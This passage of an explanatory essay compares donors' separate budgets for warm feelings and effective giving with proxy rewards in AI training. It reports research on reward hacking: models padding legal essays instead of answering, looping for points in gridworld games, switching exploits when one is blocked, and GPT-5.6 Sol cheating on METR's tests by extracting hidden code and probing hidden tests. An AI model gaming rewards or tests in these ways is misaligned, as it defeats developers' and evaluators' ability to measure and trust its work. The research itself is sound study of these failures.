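The true effect is probably smaller. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, so small studies often get published only if chance has made their results large. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. The first method extrapolated from the trend between imprecise and precise studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and gave −0.05, or no licensing. The second estimated how often null results go unpublished, adjusted for the missing ones, and gave 0.18.

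*Licensing via Credentials* gives an uncertainty range of −0.26 to 0.16 for the lower figure and 0.06 to 0.29 for the higher, so the ranges overlap between 0.06 and 0.16. A replication with 3,134 people found an effect of 0.15, just inside that overlap, but two others, with 801 and 1,274 people, found no evidence of licensing.

The size of the licensing effect may depend on whether anybody is watching. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 when others could see what participants did and 0.13 when they could not. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation, because people who are already well thought of can behave a little less well without harming their reputation.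 They compared different experiments instead of randomly assigning people to an audience, so other differences between the experiments might explain part of the gap.

If they are right, the anonymous cheque to the student in Yudkowsky's example should license very little, but the much-publicised X-Prize donation might license more. This gives donors a reason to buy warm feelings in private and to be more careful about buying status.

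The sacrifice a good deed requires may matter too. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reports that deeds requiring no sacrifice tend to make people feel freer to behave less well afterward, while those requiring some tend to make people more consistent, though researchers do not understand this well. If so, holding a door would be more likely to reduce later giving than serving soup for an hour. A worried donor can easily set up the large gift as a monthly payment before spending anything on warm feelings, so that it continues unless the donor cancels it.

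### Does kindness need practice?

Another worry is that people who help only by bank transfer will gradually stop caring. Yudkowsky shares this worry and still does some kind acts in person for this reason, so the objection applies mainly to donors who stop spending anything on warm feelings.

Research on moral consistency gives the worry some support. People who see themselves act generously may conclude that they are generous and behave accordingly, which is the opposite of moral licensing. Both effects could occur in different circumstances, so a donor can't assume that a kind act will either strengthen generosity or use it up. Caviola and Greene measured only immediate decisions and leave open the long-term effect of splitting donations. About 2,200 of their early donors made some 3,500 donations, so some gave more than once, but this is weak evidence of whether the gift to a favourite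 charity kept them giving.

Donors can also form the wrong habit. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's advice, a student reasoned that they could give ten times as much after graduating, so any effective donation now felt like a failure and they might as well buy warm feelings. Somebody replied that the point of giving effectively as a student is to practise choosing an effective charity. On this view, donors need practice at both kinds of giving, so an effective gift is worth making even when the sum is trivial.

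### One budget or several?

The 20-to-1 ratio matters less if donors pay for warm feelings and good outcomes from separate budgets, as Yudkowsky's remark about mental accounts suggests. In study 1a, the money for both came roughly from one budget, because a dollar for one charity was usually a dollar less for the other. But participants were dividing research money they had just been offered, and people may treat their own income differently.

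One contributor to the EA Forum argues that a professional who skips a donation to the local food pantry usually spends the money on eating out rather than on malaria nets. A reply pointed out that buying warm feelings supports this, since the pleasure of giving can replace other pleasures. If a donor spends $500 on warm feelings, and would otherwise have given $100 of it to the best charity and spent $400 at restaurants, the best charity loses only $100.

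The reference point matters just as much when people propose a rule for everybody. *EAs should donate 2% to warm fuzzy causes and 8% to EA*, another EA Forum post, recommends this split of one's income as an alternative to the Giving What We Can pledge, under which people promise a tenth of their income to effective charities. Someone who earns $60,000 would give $1,200 to causes that feel good and $4,800 to effective charities. Effective charities lose $1,200 if that person would otherwise have kept the full pledge and gain $4,800 if they would have given nothing, so one new donor makes up for four existing donors who switch from the pledge.

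The contributor who wrote about the food pantry suggests avoiding the loss by keeping the malaria net donation unchanged, cooking at home for a week, and giving the savings to the pantry. This works for people who can tell where the extra money came from. People who give whatever is left at the end of the month can't tell, so a fixed ratio is safer for them.

### Kindness as upkeep

The integrity objection is that there is something wrong with helping a person to keep oneself motivated. One critic of effective altruism argues that a donor who walks past a homeless person because the money would do more good elsewhere becomes alienated from the part of themselves that is moved by suffering, and that without this part, the calculating part would have nothing to optimise.

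A defender of effective altruism answered that only one value is at stake, helping people. In the defender's view, preferring people nearby to people out of sight is a bias, and calling it "integrity" does not justify it. A third person thought the critic had a point, because helping people nearby can make donors care more and give them energy to do good elsewhere. But this argument values kindness as a way to maintain the donor's motivation, which is what the critic objected to.

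The defender has the stronger argument about where most of the money should go, because the homeless person's need is not greater just because the donor can see it. But the critic is right that a person can value an encounter for its own sake, and a calculation of good done per dollar does not show that they are mistaken.

Yudkowsky's advice can accommodate this if the donor sets the budget before giving. Parents who reserve Sunday for their children, partly because they work better when rested, don't have to think about work while they play. Similarly, a donor can decide in January how much to spend on people they meet, then think only about the person when they meet one. The student who receives $10,000 is no worse off because the giver planned to enjoy giving it. The arrangement fails if the giver starts choosing recipients by how grateful they look, because recipients then have to act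 grateful.

Study 4 supports the earlier objection that donors may want more from a favourite charity than a warm feeling. People who split their donations found the split more appealing the more they felt it supported a cause they cared about, the more effective they thought it was, and the fairer it seemed. Each factor mattered independently. The advice to give each cause its own money still works for donors who care about two causes.

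### Joining the motives instead

In 2020, two contributors to the EA Forum agreed with Yudkowsky's advice for individuals but gave the opposite advice to effective altruism as a movement. They argued that a movement promoting neglected causes should also try to give those causes emotional appeal. They compared the websites of two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation's site opens with the story of a sick child, while the site of the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, relies mostly on numbers. If the malaria charity also told such stories, its donors could get warm feelings and good outcomes from one gift.

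They expected this to bring in more donations and new members, and to make people already working on these causes more productive. The evidence is thin. They based the donation claim on the identifiable victim effect, which Moche and colleagues later failed to reproduce reliably. They based the productivity claim on experiments from 2007 and 2008 that had found large effects, but were wary of those results because they knew of no replications.

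They also saw how the plan could go wrong. A charity that raises more money with films might spend more on films than it should, and new supporters drawn in by emotion might care less about results. Attention could also shift towards causes whose beneficiaries can appear on camera and away from work for people not yet born.

These dangers are Goodhart failures, and they depend on whether the warm feeling comes before or after the donor chooses a charity. A donor who has already chosen a charity by its results loses nothing by watching a film about the people it helps, and may need to spend less on warm feelings elsewhere, but one who sees the films first may choose the charity with the best film. The two contributors proposed an experiment in the safer order. After people had donated, the charity would email a beneficiary's story to a random half of them, then ask all of them how important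 the cause seemed and whether they meant to give again. The story could not affect the gift already made, though it might affect where they sent the next one.

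## What happens when an AI system is trained on a proxy reward?

A donor who notices that an appeal was misleading can ignore the feeling it produced, but AI developers depend more heavily on their proxy, a score. They score a system's responses, adjust the system to make higher-scoring responses more likely, and repeat. Anything the score leaves out doesn't directly affect the adjustments.

### From judgements to a reward

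A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. After learning from a large body of text, it can answer the same question well or badly. Developers commonly use human feedback to make good answers more likely:

1. The model writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. A person marks the better one.
3. The developers train a reward model on many such comparisons. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.
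4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The reward model's numbers represent predictions about the judge. If it scores two responses r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

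Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's responses have changed. In the ideal case, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by e^(1/β), relative to the others. This is the same tilt that the donor applied to charities earlier, with λ = 1/β, so a small β means strong optimisation pressure.

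*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two other sources of reward. A cheaper AI judge can replace the person. For mathematics and programming, a program can replace both the person and the reward model by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on code.

With human feedback, the proxy enters as soon as a person marks a response, because the person can only record which response looks better, while the developer wants the one that is better. In one case, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The reward model adds another proxy, because the language model trains on a prediction of what people would prefer. An AI judge adds its own blind spots. An automated checker is more objective but narrower. If it runs ten tests, a program that just stores the ten expected outputs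 passes all of them.

### A score that rises and then falls

Researchers need new human judgements at every stage of training to measure how far a reward model departs from human judgement, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense by replacing the humans with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They treated its scores as the true objective and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

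One way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence from the starting model is then log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues measured distance by its square root, d. Choosing from 16 responses gives a d of about 1.4, choosing from 1,000 gives 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives 3.2. They found that the average gold score follows

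gold score = d(a − bd)

where 0 is the starting model's average. The constant a describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b how quickly the gains wear away. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The slope of the gold score is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, where it started, and past that point the system is worse than it was before optimisation.

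These constants are illustrative. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion responses, but the experiments stopped at 60,000. A worse proxy has a larger b, so the gold score peaks sooner. If b is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted the results up to 60,000 well.

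One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 responses, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on individual questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

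Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, follows a different curve, d(a − b log d). It also moves much further from the starting model for a similar gain, so a safe distance for one method is not a guide to the other. Penalising divergence acted like stopping the training early. It kept the model from going too far but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because normally distributed noise alone would have slowed the score's rise without reversing it.

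The experiments measured how far the proxy departed from the gold scorer, but they did not measure how far a real judge's choices depart from what people want. The gold scorer and the proxies were similar models, so they may have made the same mistakes, which comparing their scores would not reveal. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

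### What later measurements found

Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a human-written one. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in the gold measure and may have made it worse. These methods still train on a proxy, because the comparisons are an imperfect record of what people want.

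In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much it helps to train a proxy on more data. They used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of responses, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. That highest score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

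The theory also indicates how hard a developer should optimise. The divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so doubling the divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Optimising less than this wastes information, and optimising more risks overshooting the peak.

Growth was still slow when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The gold scorer was a model, and Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences for future work.

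Developers can also collect new judgements during training and use them to update the reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, later work found that this slows the decline, although each round helps less than the one before.

### Legal essays without answers

A reward can be a poor proxy even when it is simple enough to write down exactly. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately used a reward that measured only whether a response looked like legal writing:

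reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature counted in standard deviations from the starting model's average, up to a maximum of 3. Correctness earned nothing. The researchers then tested the model on 320 new questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
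| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. The model was more accurate on the questions it did answer, but that result comes from only about 35 responses and could be chance. The starting model was right only half the time, no better than guessing, so it had little legal skill to lose.

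Sahoo and Shenk call the result strategic abstention, meaning that the model learned to avoid answering, but it may only have learned to write responses so long that its answers were cut off. The prompt told the model to put its answer at the end, and the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens (short pieces of text). In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish these explanations.

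They also prove that, under this reward, a model that never answers scores at least as well as any other model with the same average citations, jargon and length. Withholding an answer therefore doesn't lower the score, but an equally long essay that ends with an answer would score just as well. The token limit is what makes answering lower the score, because the answer takes up space that the model could fill with text that earns reward.

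The researchers tried to detect the problem with a warning score, but they built it from citations, jargon and length, the same features as the reward. Training pushed the score almost to its maximum, where it no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. They also checked whether case names had a plausible form, which cannot establish that a case exists. All 12 names they extracted passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. The study used one model and one training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

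### Boats that never finish a lap

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used simple games in which the designer knows both the proxy and the true objective. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. In some of these games, the player receives a visible reward while the researchers keep a separate hidden score for what the designer wanted.

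In Boat Race, for example, the designer wants the boat to complete laps, but the visible reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The boat can earn this reward by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow and back off.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four had done poorly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest versions earned about 22 points of visible reward in Boat Race by moving back and forth over one arrow, but they ended with a hidden score near 0, when completing laps could have earned about 50.

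Too much optimisation does not fully explain this result. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game, averaging 24 points of visible reward and 48 hidden points. If the two tests are comparable, going round the track earned at least as much visible reward as the loop. The trained models had found an easy source of points early and stopped exploring, so a wider search might have improved both scores.

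In another game, Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a penalty tile. The visible reward includes the penalty only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score, although the researchers ran out of budget before its training had settled. Both scores had started near the bottom, so training on the proxy improved performance on the true objective here but left a gap between the two scores.

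Çağatan and Zhao tried rewarding individual steps more precisely, telling the model to explore, letting it see more of its past moves, and encouraging more random choices. None of these closed the gap. Training worked well in a game about adapting to a changed layout, where the visible reward and the designer's goal were the same.

The models may have failed because the prompts never told them the designer's goal. To test this, the researchers told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so some of the failure came from missing instructions. But 22 is still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told the goal.

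The hidden score can also be misleading. In a game that tests whether a player avoids being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect. It behaved as the designer wanted without understanding what it was doing, so it might behave differently if the tile looked different.

### Learning about the scorer

Models may learn how a proxy works before they visibly exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, before reward hacking became frequent, models trained on a proxy became better at judging their own correctness, then at predicting what the proxy would reward, and then at reasoning about exploits. When researchers blocked one exploit, the models moved to others that still earned reward. Training on the true reward suppressed the hacking, but the hacking quickly returned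 when the researchers brought the proxy back. A period without visible hacking is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to hack.

A second scorer may also miss the damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which certain wording or self-praise could raise the proxy reward. After a certain point, the proxy reward kept rising while a clean version of the reward fell or levelled off. The models got worse at the tasks they had trained for, but some barely declined on a general test that used another AI model as the judge. The researchers suspect that this judge also gave higher scores for the same tricks. A second score, like a second charity evaluator, helps only if its errors differ from those of the first.

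### How should a test count cheating?

Proxies can also fail when evaluators measure a finished model. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a metric called the 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR estimates time horizons from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

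GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. A successful result therefore no longer showed that the model could do the work, and the estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

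| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success equates finding an answer with doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

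METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if future models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

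Organisations now publish cheating rates, and these are proxies too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that rates on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, range from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on another tracker, by the security company Gray Swan. The two tests use different tasks, so neither figure is a general rate of cheating. If developers trained a model to do well on either test, its rate could fall because it cheated less or because it cheated in ways the test did not catch.

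## Does giving an AI system separate objectives prevent the failure?

When developers train a system on one score, a gain on one aim can make up for a loss on another. They could score each aim separately, as Yudkowsky's donor does with fuzzies and utilons. Whether this helps depends on how they use the scores, because they still have to decide which responses training should make more likely.

### Three responses and a weighted sum

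The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted-sum reward, a single number made by adding several reward components with fixed weights. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to open a locked door, and it can respond in three ways:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for picking any lock | 10 | 0 |
| A refusal | 0 | 10 |
| A general account of how locks work, and advice to call a locksmith | 4 | 4 |

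If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the three responses' weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third response. A rule requiring a score of at least 3 on each aim does select it, because each of the other responses scores zero on one aim.

Under the donor's line rule, the third response is a poor compromise, because splitting the money equally between the two extremes would bring 5 of each. But a chatbot can't give one person half of each response. It could alternate between the extremes and also average 5 and 5, but then half the people who ask would learn to pick any lock and the other half would get no help.

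### A limit on one score

Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm in *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose title abbreviates "reinforcement learning from human feedback". People judged separately which of two responses was more helpful and which was more harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second. They then looked for the highest average reward that kept the average cost within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

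reward − m × (cost − limit)

The multiplier m rises during training when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The training objective is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the developers don't have to guess the right weight in advance.

Dai and colleagues limited the average cost because it is hard to guarantee that every possible response is safe. In the lock example, suppose average safety must be at least 3. The most helpful option is then to give full instructions 70% of the time and refuse 30% of the time, which averages 7 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Always giving the third response averages only 4 for helpfulness, so it is not chosen under a limit on the average, just as it is not chosen under a weighted sum. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to each response.

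*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) makes this distinction by calling a response safe only if its own cost is zero or less. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one response is dangerous. Counting only the excess above zero gives an average of 0.8, because the nine safe responses can't cancel out the dangerous one.

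A trained model may also exceed the limit on average cost, because developers can estimate that average only from a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the limit is met, and proposes a limit that holds with a chosen probability. For example, if costs have a standard deviation of 5 and developers test 100 responses, they need a measured average below about −0.8 to be 95% confident that the true average is below zero.

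Developers can also limit how much reward a system is trained to pursue. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for systems with several reward components, each with its own threshold. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first train without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, and use a gold scorer to find the level of reward beyond which the gold score stops improving. They repeat this several times and keep the lowest level. They then train a model to reach that level while staying close to the starting model, with no benefit for exceeding it.

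This stops training before the overoptimisation curve starts to fall, but only if developers have a gold scorer they can trust. With several components, the thresholds may also depend on each other. A readability target that was safe on its own might be too high once training also rewards brevity.

### When one reward drowns out another

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a total reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that response.

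*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when developers add up several rewards, the one that varies most between responses dominates the advantage. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training. The paper's method divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

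They tested this by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. A separate AI judge, GPT-4o mini, compared the results with the untrained model's translations. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Judge's win rate against the untrained model |
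|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO produced the highest total score and the worst translations. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it answered in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability. The other two models did better than their untrained versions even with GRPO, though MO-GRPO improved them more.

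A similar test with Chinese shows how much of this came from the readability score. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for using the wrong language, which cut GRPO's share to 1.2%. With the penalty, GRPO's win rate was 71.5%, about the same as MO-GRPO's 71.7% without it. Fixing the flawed proxy worked about as well as balancing it against the other reward. Doing both brought the win rate to 74.0%.

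Balancing rewards can also leave a system's scores almost unchanged. In another test, one reward measured the quality of responses and tended to favour long ones, while the other favoured a set length. GRPO raised the quality score of Qwen2.5-3B from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result the right one when both rewards matter, but a developer who cares more about quality might prefer GRPO's. They acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one aim, such as safety, should have priority, and that they used no human judges.

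Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that adding rewards before scaling them also hides differences between responses. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can pass or fail two tests. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the other response passes both tests, although that response is better. Their method, GDPO, scales each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then rescales the totals across a larger batch. Before that rescaling, the better response gets 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both.

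Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools correctly and in the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model achieved 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Other researchers have since used GDPO to train search agents (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026) and systems that improve image prompts (*APE*, 2026).

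Neither method favors the third response in the lock example. If the three responses form a group and each score is scaled separately, their advantages are 0.13, 0.13 and −0.26, so training makes the third response less likely. Scaling changes the weights on the scores, but the third response doesn't have the highest weighted total under any weights.

### Putting one aim first

Halving a reward's weight may not halve its influence. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within the limit. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight reached 0.25. Writing short answers is much easier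 than writing correct ones, so the model could earn nearly all of the length reward even when that reward was small.

Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct, an approach that earlier researchers had used:

| Length reward | Training | Correct on AIME | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
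| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. With the new condition, GDPO made it slightly more accurate and still removed most of the overlong answers. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect under this condition. But the AIME differences are small. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so the 4.4-point gap between GDPO and GRPO in the last two rows is a little more than one problem.

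A condition like this doesn't always protect both aims. If safety in the lock example counts only when helpfulness is at least 3, the totals with equal weights become 10, 0 and 8, so the chatbot still gives full instructions. If each score counts only when the other is at least 3, the totals are 0, 0 and 8, and the chatbot chooses the third response.

Developers can also make a secondary reward too small to outweigh a large difference in the main one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on a correctness score between 0 and 1, with a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful documents, so a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. But the bonus can still outweigh smaller differences in correctness. An answer with a correctness score of 0.6 and the full bonus gets 0.85, which beats one with a correctness score of 0.8 and no bonus.

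### Is one number enough?

These methods bear on a dispute about whether a single number can express everything a system should aim for. Much of reinforcement learning relies on the reward hypothesis, the idea that goals amount to maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, reproduces this wording from Richard Sutton and Michael Littman.

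In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence, without a separate objective for each. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number is not enough. They quote Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also dispute Silver and colleagues' view that methods with several objectives are solutions to special cases and that a more general approach is preferable.

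The lock example rules out weighted sums, but other ways of combining the two scores into a single number rank the third response highest. Multiplying the scores gives 0, 0 and 16. A reward of 1 when both scores reach 3, and 0 otherwise, also works. Silver and colleagues can accept the example and reply that the designer combined the scores in the wrong way.

A single number is harder to use when the goal concerns totals. Suppose a system writes two responses and the designer wants a high product of the *total* scores. A response scoring (10, 0) followed by one scoring (0, 10) gives totals of 10 and 10, with a product of 100. Two responses scoring (4, 4) give totals of 8 and 8, with a product of 64. But if the system is rewarded after each response with the product of that response's scores, the first pair earns 0 and the second pair earns 32. To reward the totals correctly, the designer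 has to make the second reward depend on the first response.

Averages cause a similar problem. Under the limit on average safety, the best plan was a mixture of full instructions and refusals. No fixed reward for each response can make that mixture the only best plan, because every mixture is equally good if instructions and refusals earn the same reward, and always choosing the response with the higher reward is better if they don't. The reward could instead depend on past responses. The system would still receive one number, but somebody would have to keep two running scores to calculate it.

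Separate scores make problems easier to notice, whether or not one number is enough in principle. In the Japanese experiment, GRPO raised the sum while accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at the sum would have thought training had worked.

Reward models that judge complete responses usually give each one a single score, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, because very different responses can receive the same score. If a valid proof and a made-up argument score equally, training won't favor the proof. Separate scores for validity and style could distinguish the two, provided the validity score can detect the made-up argument. They would help less if a confident style also raised the validity score.

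### Why a reward is not like a gift

Separate scores with a limit on each give an AI system some of the benefit that Yudkowsky's donor gets from making two purchases. A readable text can't make up for a failed translation, just as a moving encounter with a student can't replace the $200,000 for the best charity.

A donor who spends $1 on fuzzies for every $20 on utilons knows how much the fuzzies cost, but a developer who gives style a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 20 has not set the same limit on style, because its influence also depends on how much the scores vary. If style scores vary 20 times as much as accuracy scores between responses, the two have equal influence on GRPO's advantage. The length experiment shows that even a correctly scaled weight may have little effect when one aim is much easier to achieve than the other.

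The donor's purchases are also easier to keep separate than an AI system's objectives. After the billionaire helps the student, the warm feeling need not affect where the rest of the money goes. A reward, however, changes the system that answers every later request. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, it earned the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Giving may change a donor's habits too, but the donor can still use a different procedure for each purchase.

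Developers can keep the objectives out of the model's parameters by applying them only while the model is writing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its choice of words to balance reward against cost. This is closer to the donor's separate decisions, because a developer can change the balance later without retraining the model. However, the reward and cost scores are still proxies, and using them to choose words puts optimisation pressure on them.

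The comparison with donors is weakest here. A donor who buys warm feelings wants the feeling itself, so a feeling produced by a good story is still what the donor paid for. A developer doesn't want a high safety score for its own sake, and gains nothing if the system gets one by a trick.

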